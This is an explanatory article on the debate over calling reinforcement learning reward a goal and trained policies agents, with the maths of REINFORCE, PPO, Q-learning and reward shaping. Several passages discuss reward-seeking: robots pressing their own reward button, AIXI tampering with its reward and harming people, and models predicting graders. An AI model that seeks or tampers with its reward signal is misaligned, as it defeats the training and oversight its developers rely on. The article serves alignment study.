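# Proposals to stop calling reinforcement learning reward a goal and trained policies agents

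## What do "reward", "policy" and "agent" mean, and who wants to change the words?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system improves by trial and error. The system acts, a training process scores the result with a number called reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chatbots. They conventionally call the system that acts an agent.

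"Reward" and "agent" come from ordinary English, where a reward is something people want and an agent is someone who acts for reasons. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, think these everyday meanings do harm. Someone who hears that an agent receives reward may assume that the trained system wants the reward and plans to get it. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, has made this argument since 2022 and has proposed other words.

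### The reinforcement learning loop

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto use the example of a battery-powered robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It appears in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of their standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*.

At each time step, the robot's software reads a state, which is the information it has about the situation. The textbook example has only two states, high battery and low battery. The software then selects an action. With a low battery, it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back and recharge. One step later, it receives a new state and a reward. The reward is +1 for each can, −3 if the battery dies and someone has to rescue the robot, and zero on most other steps.

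Sutton and Barto count everything except the decision-making software as part of the environment, including the motors, the sensors and the mechanism that computes the reward. They put the reward there because it defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. This is a stipulation of the model, but a physical robot with an arm might well be able to reach that mechanism.

The return is the total of the rewards from a given step onward. Suppose the robot searches three times in a row, finds a can, finds another, and then runs flat. Its rewards are 1, 1 and −3, and its return is −1. Had it searched, recharged and searched again, with one can per search, the rewards would have been 1, 0 and 1, for a return of 2. Engineers often give later rewards less weight, multiplying by a discount rate γ (a number between 0 and 1) for every step of delay:

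G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ at 0.9 the two returns become −0.53 and 1.81, so the trip to the charger still comes out ahead.

A policy maps each state to the probabilities of the possible actions. At low battery, the robot's policy might give recharging a probability of 0.7, searching 0.2 and waiting 0.1. With two states, the whole policy fits in a small table. A robot that steers by camera images faces far too many states for a table, so engineers compute the probabilities with a neural network, called the policy network. A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Strictly, the network and the policy are different things, because the network produces a score for each possible action and a separate sampling rule turns the scores into a choice. The same network with a different sampling rule gives a different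 policy.

During training the robot goes through many episodes, which are attempts with a beginning and an end, and the algorithm uses the rewards to change the weights, in many systems by a calculation called a policy gradient. When training ends, the weights in the simplest case stay fixed. The robot then works with the policy it has, and nobody needs to compute rewards for it. The effect of reward is therefore a question about training, and the robot's goal, if it has one, is a question about the finished policy. The word "agent" makes these questions easy to confuse because Sutton and Barto apply it to "the learner and decision maker" together.

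### How developers train language models

Developers build a chatbot in stages. They first train a network, without any reward, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in huge amounts of text. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) describes the usual next steps. Developers fine-tune the network on text that people have annotated. People then compare pairs of its answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the models that have benefited from this procedure, called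 reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When a computer can check the answer, as with code or arithmetic, an automatic grader such as a set of tests can supply the reward instead.

The terms used for the robot also apply to a language model. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the network together with its sampling rule. The reward is typically given once, for a whole answer. An important difference is that the robot's network may start untrained, while a language model has already been trained on a large amount of text, some of it about reinforcement learning, before it receives its first reward.

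### The usage in dispute

In the introduction to their textbook, Sutton and Barto define reinforcement learning as learning how to map situations to actions "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". They write that the agent's sole objective is to maximize its total reward over the long run, and they compare rewards to pleasure and pain. In the third chapter, they add that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. After several examples, they conclude that "the agent always learns to maximize its reward."

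The *Introduction* also describes reward more plainly, as the primary basis for altering the policy. If low reward follows an action, the policy may change to select another action next time. This description gives reward a role in training without assuming that anything wants it. Sutton and Barto also warn that "reinforcement learning" names a problem, a class of methods and a field of study, and that failing to distinguish the problem from the methods causes confusion. "Maximize" can be read charitably as stating the problem, which is to find a policy with a high return. On that reading the definition is harmless, because it leaves open what goes on inside the policy that training finds. The sentence about what the agent always learns is harder to defend, and Turner counts Sutton and Barto among those who expect trained policies to pursue reward.

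Sutton and Barto explain in a footnote to their textbook that they prefer "agent" to the engineers' term "controller" because it means something to a wider audience. People are less likely to ask what a system wants if it is called a controller.

### The proposals

Drexler (2019) objected before Turner did. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he complained that AI safety discussions sometimes treated reinforcement learning systems as agents trying to maximize reward, and treated reward as utility, the decision theorist's measure of how good an outcome is. Drexler distinguished between the developers, the training system and the trained product. The training system gives rewards rather than receiving them. Its product need not be an agent, since researchers have used reinforcement learning to design the architecture of other neural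 networks.

Drexler's evidence against equating reward with utility came from a DeepMind project that trained agents to play multiple Atari games. The games' scores have no common scale, so the researchers could not just add them up. They had to keep adjusting the numbers so that each game still provided a useful learning signal. Numbers that engineers can rescale whenever learning stalls are an odd measure of value. Drexler allowed that reward-seeking agents can sometimes be useful models, and he thought systems driven by reinforcement learning could still be dangerous. He put "rewards" in quotation marks but offered no new word, and he kept using "agent".

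In July 2022 Turner published *Reward is not the optimization target*, the essay that started most of the later argument. He had not read Drexler's report, and later acknowledged that Drexler had made similar points well before him. By "optimization target" Turner meant the quantity that a policy is actually trying to optimize. He called a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button to issue reward whenever a robot puts trash in the can. A robot that was a reward optimizer would press the button itself and leave the trash on the floor.

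Turner then replaced "reward" with "cognition-updater", because the number changes how the network processes information. He asked whether the robot would seize a button that issues cognition-updates. The answer seems obviously yes if the button is said to issue reward, but it takes an argument once the word is changed. Turner argued from what past training had strengthened in the robot and concluded that it would not. In November 2022 he withdrew the essay's statement that reward in general reinforces the computations that came before it, and in September 2023 he added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn without planning through a model of the environment.

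Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* followed in December 2022. Ringer presented it as a rewrite of part of Turner's essay in language he found clearer, and admitted that he had misunderstood this himself. People often explain reinforcement learning by comparing the model to a dog that learns to sit because it likes biscuits. Ringer pointed out that in the usual procedure the model acts through a batch of episodes, a reward function then grades the actions, and the algorithm alters the model's weights. The model never receives the grade. To illustrate his view that reward selects behaviour rather than motivating the model, he imagined asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the ones that don't. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, though no dog has ever eaten a biscuit.

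The breeding analogy is loose, because training adjusts one network a little at a time rather than choosing among whole animals. A reader of Ringer's post noted that engineers could give the model the reward value as an input, though the common methods don't, so Ringer's observation is about standard practice. Ringer ended by asking readers to take any argument in which a model acts to "get reward", restate it without the word "reward", and see whether it is still convincing.

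Turner addressed the word "agent" in 2023, in *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*. He believed that agentic systems, those that plan toward goals they represent internally, account for most of the risk of human extinction from AI. He therefore wanted to know which training methods produce them, and he thought that calling every trained policy an agent assumes the answer. He would call a policy agentic only after finding out that it plans this way. An appendix to the post proposed two more changes, which brought his replacements to four, including the 2022 coinage.

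| Usual term | Replacement | Turner's reason |
|---|---|---|
| reward | cognition-updater (2022) | Describes what the number does in training, without the suggestion of pleasure |
| reward | reinforcement (2023) | More accurate for policy-gradient methods, and neutral in tone |
| agent | policy (2023) | Already standard, and silent on whether the system plans or has goals |
| optimal policy | reinforcement-maximizing policy (2023) | "Optimal" makes the policy sound good and smart, and suggests that the function ought to be maximized |

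Turner conceded that "reinforcement function" is not standard and needs explaining each time. The proposal would also give "reinforcement" two meanings, because the word already names the change that makes a network more likely to act in a certain way, and it would now name the number that causes that change as well. Replacing "reward" would not fix every misleading sentence, either. One of the passages Turner criticized in *Reward is not the optimization target*, from an older survey of the field, already uses "reinforcement", the word he prefers. It says the agent has to look for a policy that "maximizes some long-run measure of reinforcement".

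### Three claims

The 2022 essay announced two senses in which reward is not the optimization target. Looking back in December 2025, Turner counted three claims and wrote that he should have set out the missing one, which now stands first:

1. Reward is not the optimization target by definition.
2. In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals.
3. Systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily optimize the reward signal.

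The claim about definitions is a point of logic. The meaning of "reinforcement learning" doesn't imply that the trash robot will care about its counter, so anyone who thinks it will needs to give a reason. The claim about reward functions concerns whether the people who write them use +1 per can to express how good it is to have a can picked up, or merely as a setting that happens to produce a tidy robot. The last claim is a prediction about trained systems, so experiments can provide evidence for or against it.

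Each of these claims can be false while the others are true, with one exception. If a designer writes a reward function that states exactly what she wants, but training produces a robot that pursues something else, the claim about reward functions is wrong and the prediction is right. If she adds points for approaching a can only to speed up learning, and the robot ends up pursuing only points, the prediction is wrong and the claim about reward functions is still right. The exception is that the prediction, if true, settles the point about definitions, because a system trained on reward that pursues something else is a counterexample to the definition. The reverse does not follow, because showing that reward-seeking is not guaranteed does not show how likely it is.

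People easily confuse these claims, partly because the phrase "optimization target" doesn't specify whose target is meant. In a comment on his 2022 essay, Turner recalled a talk in which Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner with influence on AI policy, had presented reinforcement learning as a process that trains reward maximizers. According to Turner, whose account is the only one given there, Bengio was incredulous when he disagreed. Another reader suggested that the two had talked past each other. Bengio could have meant that the training process searches for a policy that gets as much reward as possible, while Turner meant that the trained policy need not be seeking reward. Both claims can be true. Turner replied that he was pretty sure Bengio had meant the trained policies, though he thought Bengio had later seemed to back away from that claim.

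Olli Järviniemi reviewed the essay favourably, withdrew his endorsement and then restored it. He still thought that reward is not by definition something trained systems pursue, and that this was worth saying. But he also thought various forms of reward-seeking very likely, and regretted that a casual reader of his review might have concluded that they were unlikely.

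## What does reward do to a network during training?

During training, an update rule uses reward to change the network's weights. Ronald Williams published one of the simplest such rules, REINFORCE, in 1992. Developers have used a modified version from 2017, proximal policy optimization (PPO), to train chatbots. Turner's essay was mainly about this family of algorithms.

### The REINFORCE update

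Suppose a system has to choose once among several actions. Write π(a) for the probability that its policy gives to action a, R(a) for the reward that follows, and θ for the network's weights. The algorithm tries to increase the expected reward J, which is the average reward over all the actions, weighted by their probabilities:

J = Σ π(a) R(a)

To do this it needs the gradient of J, written ∇J. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, and it gives the direction in which to move the weights to raise J fastest. The weights affect how likely each action is, but they don't affect how much reward the action earns. A can is worth +1 whichever network picks it up. The gradient therefore acts only on the probabilities:

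∇J = Σ R(a) ∇π(a)

Computing this sum directly would mean trying every action. Calculus offers a way around that. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity inside it divided by that quantity, so ∇π(a) equals π(a) ∇log π(a). Substituting this gives:

∇J = Σ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a)

Each term now carries the weight π(a), which is how often the policy takes that action. The algorithm can therefore estimate the sum by letting the system act and averaging over the actions it happens to take. For a single action, the update is:

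θ ← θ + α R(a) ∇log π(a)

The last factor is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The learning rate α sets the size of the step, and the reward multiplies it.

An episode with many actions works in much the same way. The probability of the whole episode is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms disappear from the gradient because they don't depend on the weights. REINFORCE is therefore model-free, meaning it doesn't require a model of the environment. In the batch version given in *Stepping Through Policy Gradients*, the algorithm adds up the gradients for all the actions in each episode, multiplies each sum by that episode's total reward, and averages the results over the batch.

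Reward enters the weight update only as a multiplier on a gradient. With a single episode, doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. The update rule does not put the reward into the network's input or otherwise give the network information that a reward exists.

The multiplier also doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. If a language model writes a 300-token answer that earns a reward of 1, REINFORCE multiplies the gradients of all 300 tokens by the same number, including those of a false start that the model later corrected. The tokens' probabilities don't all rise equally, because a token that was already almost certain has a gradient close to zero. Turner explained reinforcement with the example of someone eating pizza, whose brain identifies the thoughts that led to the pleasant taste and strengthens them. Plain REINFORCE doesn't identify the useful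 steps within an episode and relies instead on averaging over thousands of answers. False starts appear more often in the bad answers, so useful tokens are reinforced more overall.

### How a positive reward can weaken behaviour

Consider a very small network with two possible actions, A and B, and one adjustable score for each. A standard formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

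π(A) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. The system takes action A and the reward is 1. With a softmax, the gradient of log π(A) is 1 − π(A) = 0.5 for A's score and −π(B) = −0.5 for B's. With a learning rate of 0.5, the update raises A's score to 0.25 and lowers B's to −0.25, so the probability of A rises to about 62%.

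In practice engineers usually subtract a number called a baseline from the reward before multiplying. It is typically an estimate of the reward the policy gets on average. The baseline changes the result of the same action with the same reward:

| Baseline | Reward minus baseline | New score for A | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 62% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −1 | −0.25 | 38% |

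If action B gave a reward of 3, a natural baseline would be 2, the average reward of a policy that chooses evenly between the two actions. Without a baseline, the update is noisy, because taking A raises A's probability to 62%, while taking B cuts it to about 18%. The baseline removes this noise, and A falls to 38% whichever action the system takes. The average change in A's score is −0.25 with or without the baseline. Subtracting a constant from every reward never changes the average step, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and the constant's effects therefore cancel on average.

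So an action that gets a positive reward can become less likely. On average, action A does so even without the baseline, because action B gets a higher reward. The everyday meaning of "reward" obscures this, and so does Turner's preferred term, "reinforcement". A reader told that action A received a reinforcement of 1 would reasonably expect A to become more likely.

In November 2022, Turner withdrew his claim that reward in general reinforces the computations that preceded it. He did so because he had come to think that updates can create new computations as well as strengthen existing ones, not because of baselines. In his pizza example, a person might come away with a new thought about not buying pizza when nearly full. The revised *Reward is not the optimization target* describes reward as making certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. This description still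 needs qualifying, because a reward below the baseline makes those actions less likely.

PPO keeps the multiplier but replaces reward minus baseline with the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than expected. To produce this estimate, engineers train a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each state. PPO also limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy, by removing the incentive to push an action's probability much beyond its old value. With a common limit of 20%, a first step that raised action A's probability from 50% to 62% would pass the limit, so a second step on the same sample would do nothing. *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization*, a page from a deep reinforcement learning tutorial, calls it slightly inaccurate to describe PPO as a policy gradient algorithm, though most people do.

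The simple rule also works in practice. Cameron Wolfe explains in *REINFORCE: Easy Online RL for LLMs* that REINFORCE and a close variant perform about as well as PPO on language models. In the variant, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the baseline for each answer is the average score of the others. An answer that scores 0.8 becomes less likely if the others average 0.9.

### Ringer's selection account

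In the update rule, the model acts before its actions are scored. Ringer's comparison with dog breeding depends on this order. Reward selects the model's parameters (weights), and the model never receives the reward.

*Models Don't "Get Reward"* also describes training from the model's side, as if the model were conscious. It would wake up with no memories, take some actions and fall unconscious. Then it would wake again with no memories and a slightly altered tendency to act in certain ways, without ever having experienced a reward.

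This is an accurate picture of plain policy-gradient training, but it doesn't support Ringer's conclusion that, because the model doesn't see the reward, any goal it learns will obviously be something other than getting more reward. A student who has some idea of what examiners like can try to please one without ever seeing the marks. A language model that has read about reinforcement learning could likewise predict how its answers will score and act on that prediction. If the answers then scored well, the update would make that behaviour more likely. Ringer himself described a hypothetical model that pursues an internal goal closely correlated with the reward a human would give, and he thought training would obviously favour it.

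A reader replying to *Models Don't "Get Reward"* disputed even the word "obviously". Training moves the weights in small steps, so it can't reach a model that pursues such a goal if all the models near it would earn little reward, even if that model would earn a lot. REINFORCE also learns only from actions the system takes. If the trash robot never presses the reward button in training, no update comes from a button press, although updates from other actions may still change how likely it is to press the button.

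### Algorithms in which reward reaches the decision

Ringer was describing what he called vanilla reinforcement learning. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies a wider range of algorithms. REINFORCE and PPO are model-free policy gradient algorithms. Other model-free algorithms learn the values of actions, and model-based algorithms such as MuZero use a model of the environment. Several of these algorithms do use reward, or an estimate of it, in choosing actions.

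In PPO, the critic learns directly from reward. When readers raised this, Ringer answered that the critic works only in the training step and plays no part in choosing actions. One reader replied that engineers often have the actor (the policy network) and the critic share weights. Training the critic to predict reward then changes the actor as well, and the reader thought this gives the actor all the information about reward it needs for most practical purposes. This is a fair correction to the idea that the policy network can contain no trace of reward, since the shared layers may well contain features that predict it. But sharing weights doesn't settle whether the actor uses those features to choose actions.

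Q-learning gives the estimate a direct role. The system keeps an estimate Q of the return that will follow from each action in each state, and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate toward the reward it just observed plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is any action available there. Suppose the can-collecting robot recharges at low battery, where its estimate for recharging is 1.0. It gets a reward of 0 and moves to high battery, where its best estimate is 2.0. With γ at 0.9 the target is 1.8, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the estimate for recharging rises to 1.4. In this rule, reward is part of the target for a prediction, so it no longer multiplies the probability of an action.

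A trained Q-learning system therefore does choose the action it predicts will bring the most reward, but its predictions come from training. If the owners disconnected the reward counter after training and left the estimates fixed, the robot would go on collecting cans. Whether it would press a reward button depends on its estimate for pressing. If it has never tried the button, that estimate depends on how the network happens to generalize from other actions.

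Tree search adds planning. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, looks ahead through possible moves before it plays. At each step of the imagined game it picks the move with the highest score, which is the move's average result so far plus a bonus if it has been explored little. When the search stops short of the end of the game, a network estimates how good the position is. MuZero works similarly, but it isn't given the rules, so it learns its own model of the game, including the rewards.

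Turner and Gwern Branwen, a writer who follows machine learning research, disagreed about whether AlphaZero optimizes reward. Turner thought it doesn't, because its search relies mostly on learned estimates, and the network may have learned to value something that tends to accompany winning, such as capturing pieces. Branwen answered that search corrects these errors. With enough search, the program reaches the ends of games and counts actual wins and losses, so the network's estimates only save time. He pointed out that such programs, when ahead, will give up pieces or territory to make victory more certain, because a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

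Branwen is right about unlimited search, and the sacrifices are evidence that practical search also overrides crude proxies. However, chess is a poor test of Turner's definition. A reward optimizer would rather get the reward without doing the task than do the task and get no reward. In chess the reward is for winning, so the program never faces that choice. The search also considers only legal moves, so the program can't choose to interfere with the computer that records the result.

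A planner with an explicit reward model comes closest to the popular picture. It considers several courses of action, computes the reward each would bring, and carries out the one with the highest reward. What it pursues still depends on what the reward model describes. If the model counts cans in the bin, the planner will try to get cans into the bin. If the model predicts the reading on the reward counter, and the planner can predict that pressing a button raises the reading, it will rank pressing the button above collecting cans. Turner accepts that a system that works mostly by explicitly searching for reward is optimizing reward.

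AIXI, a theoretical design by Marcus Hutter, is the extreme case. It considers every computer program that could explain what it has observed so far, gives simpler programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Reward is one of its observations, so it tries to control the signal itself. Turner agreed that AIXI would tamper with its reward and kill people, but he considered this irrelevant to alignment in practice. His reasons were that AIXI is explicitly designed to maximize reward and that, as far as he knew, real systems trained by reinforcement learning do not become more like it as they become more intelligent.

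Best-of-n sampling is an easy way to do something similar to explicit search with a language model. The model writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. The combined system selects for reward every time someone uses it, but the language model inside it may have no tendency to seek reward. Whether the system seeks reward therefore depends on whether "the system" includes the scoring step.

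Reward can also be an input. Engineers train a Decision Transformer on recorded episodes to predict the next action from the preceding events and the return, which is the total reward still to come. A user then enters a desired return, and the network produces actions like those that accompanied such returns in the recordings. If the user asks for a low return, the network may well play badly. Ringer acknowledged that these networks do get reward, but he regarded them as generative models, which imitate data, and didn't think they want it. The example shows that a network can take reward as an input without pursuing a high one.

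A language model can receive its scores in the same literal sense if someone pastes its earlier answers and their grades into the prompt and asks for a better attempt. The grades are then part of the text from which it predicts the next token, so they can affect its next answer without any change to the weights.

### The objection about scope

This variety matters because *Reward is not the optimization target* referred to deep reinforcement learning agents in general until September 2023, when Turner narrowed its scope in a note to model-free policy gradient methods. Branwen thought the essay had done harm by leading readers to believe a much broader claim. He called this class of algorithms narrow and largely obsolete, and argued that it excludes humans and language models because both can model the world and plan.

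He also argued that the note doesn't fix the problem with the essay, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that does respond to reward. His example, which he credited to the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, is a choice between two levers where only the left one gives a reward.

Turner's description fits well with a simple network that gets no input and is trained with REINFORCE to choose between two levers. When the left lever gives the reward, the network learns to choose left. If the reward moves to the right lever after training has stopped, the network keeps choosing left. Resuming training will change this, but slowly, because the updates first have to reverse the learned preference for left.

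The same algorithm can also train a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, with the history of its rewards as input. If the payout moves back and forth between the levers during training, and then moves again after training stops, the network picks the wrong lever perhaps five times, gets nothing, and switches, even though its weights haven't changed. Branwen interprets this as REINFORCE having produced a second learning algorithm inside the network, one that tracks the payout and does optimize reward.

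This shows that even if a training algorithm doesn't plan for reward, we can't infer that the policy it trains doesn't either. It is weaker evidence that language models pursue reward. The recurrent network switches because it can observe its rewards and because its training made switching useful. A language model in ordinary training doesn't see its reward, although it may see closely related information such as test results. Switching doesn't prove planning, either. Branwen himself noted that a one-line program could replace the recurrent network by repeating the last choice while recent rewards are high and changing it otherwise.

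Turner replied that Branwen had misunderstood him. His essay had analysed only the model-free case, but he thought its lesson applied more widely. He considered the important factor to be how much of a system's performance comes from explicit search for reward. He had already guessed in a footnote that he would reach similar conclusions about many model-based algorithms.

They also disagree about where language models belong. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, policy gradient methods, including PPO and REINFORCE, popularized this kind of training for language models. On this basis, language models fall within the scope of Turner's note. Branwen counts them as model-based because they have learned to imitate text by people who model the world and make plans.

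Much of this dispute is about what the label "model-free" applies to. Turner is classifying the training algorithm, such as PPO, which needs no model of the environment to compute an update. Branwen is classifying the trained network, which may have learned to predict the consequences of its actions, whatever algorithm produced it. Both descriptions can be correct for the same chatbot. One participant in the discussion suggested dropping the label outside classic reinforcement learning, because its meaning is unclear there, and asking instead which properties of a model lead it to optimize reward.

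Branwen's claim that humans and language models optimize reward needs more support than the label "model-based" provides. He accepted that model-based algorithms can produce systems that don't optimize reward, and that model-free algorithms can produce systems that do. When he offered humans as an example, one reader objected that he himself could certainly plan, yet would refuse to leave his family for a machine that gave him perfect experiences.

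The field's history helps explain why people came to see trained networks as reward maximizers. Another participant recalled that DQN, DeepMind's Q-learning system for Atari games, and AlphaGo, its Go program, were among the most celebrated results of the mid-2010s. Both choose actions by comparing learned estimates of success, and many people expected later AI to be built the same way. Developers instead trained leading language models with policy gradients, whose update rule contains no such comparison. The rule neither requires nor prevents a model from making comparisons in its own reasoning, however, and these models now often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, where they can compare options and predict how a grader will respond.

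## Does a reward function state the designer's goal?

Turner's second claim, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, is that it is usually inappropriate to treat reward as a measure of how good a state or action is. As far as he could tell, most practitioners treat it that way. He saw the +1 for putting trash in the can as part of a reinforcement schedule, a plan for which kinds of behaviour training should strengthen. He allowed that his prediction about trained systems might depend on the algorithm, but he thought this second claim held for any algorithm that uses reward to compute local updates.

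### The reward hypothesis

The opposing view is the reward hypothesis, that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximizing expected total reward. Sutton proposed it in 2004 and repeated it in his textbook with Barto. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues explain why the hypothesis matters. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If he was right and every goal amounts to maximizing reward, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

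*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposed that maximizing even a simple reward, in a rich enough environment, would require every ability we associate with intelligence. In one of its examples, a system gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this very well, it might have to recognize pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help, and build a corporation that collects pebbles. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) disputed the paper in a journal reply.

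The pebble argument is about what a system must be able to do to earn a lot of reward. It doesn't show whether such a system would care about reward, pebbles or something else. Silver and colleagues write that they don't delve into the nature of the agent, meaning whatever selects the actions. They call reward a measurement of progress towards a goal, which is the view Turner rejects. But in a footnote they allow that designers may give a learning system a reward that differs from the design goal, if they choose that reward to serve the goal.

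### Which goals can a reward function express?

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the reward hypothesis mathematically. They imagined a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning system, Bob, that maximizes whatever reward she provides. They distinguished the task from the means by which Alice conveys it to Bob, and suggested that reward is the means. Their account, published a year before Turner's essay, already differs somewhat from the view that reward is the goal.

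They proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, which depends only on the present step. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do. If a reward function makes both always going north and always going east optimal from every square, then a robot that alternates between north and east does equally well, even though it fails the task. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) gives a similar case. No Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because any reward that makes the even mixture optimal also makes playing rock every time optimal.

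Such cases aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, for small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, for some of the sets, no reward function made exactly those policies optimal. But adding information to the state often removes the obstacle. If the state includes the robot's last move, Alice can easily express the task about directions by giving +1 for repeating that move.

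Bowling and colleagues worked out general conditions. They took a goal to be a ranking of histories (sequences of observations and actions) and of gambles between histories. They proved that a Markov reward function can reproduce the ranking if and only if it satisfies five axioms. The first four come from the standard theory of expected utility:

- The ranking compares every pair of options, though it may count them as equal.
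- It has no cycles.
- Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never reverses the preference between them.
- If one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.

The fifth axiom is about time. Putting the same step in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step. When all five hold, the value U of a history breaks down into a reward r for the first step and the discounted value of the rest:

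U(step, then rest) = r(step) + γ(step) × U(rest)

The task about directions breaks the fifth axiom, because whether north or east is the better move depends on the previous move. A limit on average risk breaks the third axiom. Suppose the owner of the can-collecting robot wants as many cans as possible, with at most a 5% chance of a breakdown. Plan A brings in 5 cans with a 4% chance of a breakdown, and plan B brings in 9 cans with an 8% chance, so she prefers A. If a coin toss decides whether the robot carries out the plan or stays safely on its charger, A brings in 2.5 cans on average with a 2% chance of a breakdown, and B brings in 4.5 with a 4% chance. Both are now within the limit, so she prefers B. No Markov reward function reproduces these preferences.

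At the other extreme, the hypothesis can be true for trivial reasons. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if the goal is only for the system to follow one particular policy, with a fixed action for each state, the designer can give +1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other. These rewards identify the right actions but don't record what the actions are meant to achieve.

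The theorems show whether suitable reward values exist, but not that engineers choose them or that a network trained on them will end up with the designer's goal. Abel and colleagues assume that Bob maximizes reward, and they explicitly ignore how reward affects learning. They leave for future work the question Turner cares about most, which is whether reward can induce the right kinds of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

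The word "maximize" can also mislead. Bowling and colleagues suggest in a footnote that any system able to achieve all goals would have to maximize reward, "at least implicitly". An observer can describe a system that collects cans perfectly as maximizing a reward for cans, even if nobody ever computed that reward. The description fits the system's behaviour but doesn't show what reward the training process actually used.

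The strongest objections from within the field concern the axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the reward hypothesis as the third dogma, though they say the label hardly fits, since Sutton offered it as a hypothesis and it has led to much of the field's success. They object that a designer who writes a Markov reward function forces her goal to obey all five axioms, even if they don't suit it. The first axiom requires that any two experiences be comparable, such as a walk on the beach and eating breakfast, but some philosophers think that certain values, such as happiness and justice, can't be measured on a common scale. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan recommend staying open to other ways of describing goals. Their criticism is compatible with the view Turner opposes, because they don't dispute that a reward function states a goal when that goal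 satisfies the axioms.

### Reward shaping

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide learning. A robot rewarded only for reaching a distant charger may wander for a long time without learning anything, so engineers also reward it for getting closer. In a footnote, Turner cites reward shaping as the most prominent counterexample to the idea that reward represents what the designer ultimately wants.

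The extra rewards can make the best policy one that the designer didn't want. In a gridworld that is a corridor of four squares, A, B, C and D, a robot starts at A, and the episode ends when it reaches a charger at D. Every move gives a reward of −1, so the direct trip takes three moves and returns −3. If an engineer adds a bonus of 3 for every move from A to B, that move gives 2 and the move back still gives −1, so each round trip adds 1 to the return. The best policy is then to move back and forth between A and B forever.

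Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards without this danger. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds to every move the change in potential:

extra reward = γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

When γ is 1, the extra rewards for any trip add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, because the potentials in between cancel. A round trip therefore earns nothing extra. They proved that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policy, and that for any other added reward, there are environments where the best policy under the new reward is not the best at the original task.

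The table shows two potentials for the corridor. The first is minus the distance to the charger, which gives −3, −2, −1 and 0. The second, a deliberately perverse choice, is 5 at A and 0 everywhere else.

| Move or trip | Original reward | With distance potential | With perverse potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 0 | −6 |
| B to A | −1 | −2 | +4 |
| B to C | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C to B | −1 | −2 | −1 |
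| C to D | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total, direct trip | −3 | 0 | −8 |
| Total, with one return to A | −5 | −2 | −10 |

The distance potential changes the reward for every move. The perverse potential gives a large penalty for the useful first move and a reward of +4 for going backwards from B to A. In every column, though, the direct trip still scores exactly 2 more than the detour, and going straight to the charger is the best policy. The +4 therefore doesn't mean that the designer wants the robot to go backwards.

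### Does shaping support Turner?

Shaping shows that the reward for a single step need not measure how good the step is, but it is weaker evidence that a reward function as a whole contains no information about what is good. All three columns of the table rank complete trips from A in the same order, with the same gaps between them, and that ranking fairly represents what the robot's owner wants. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set of changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies. This evidence suggests that many reward functions can encode the same goal.

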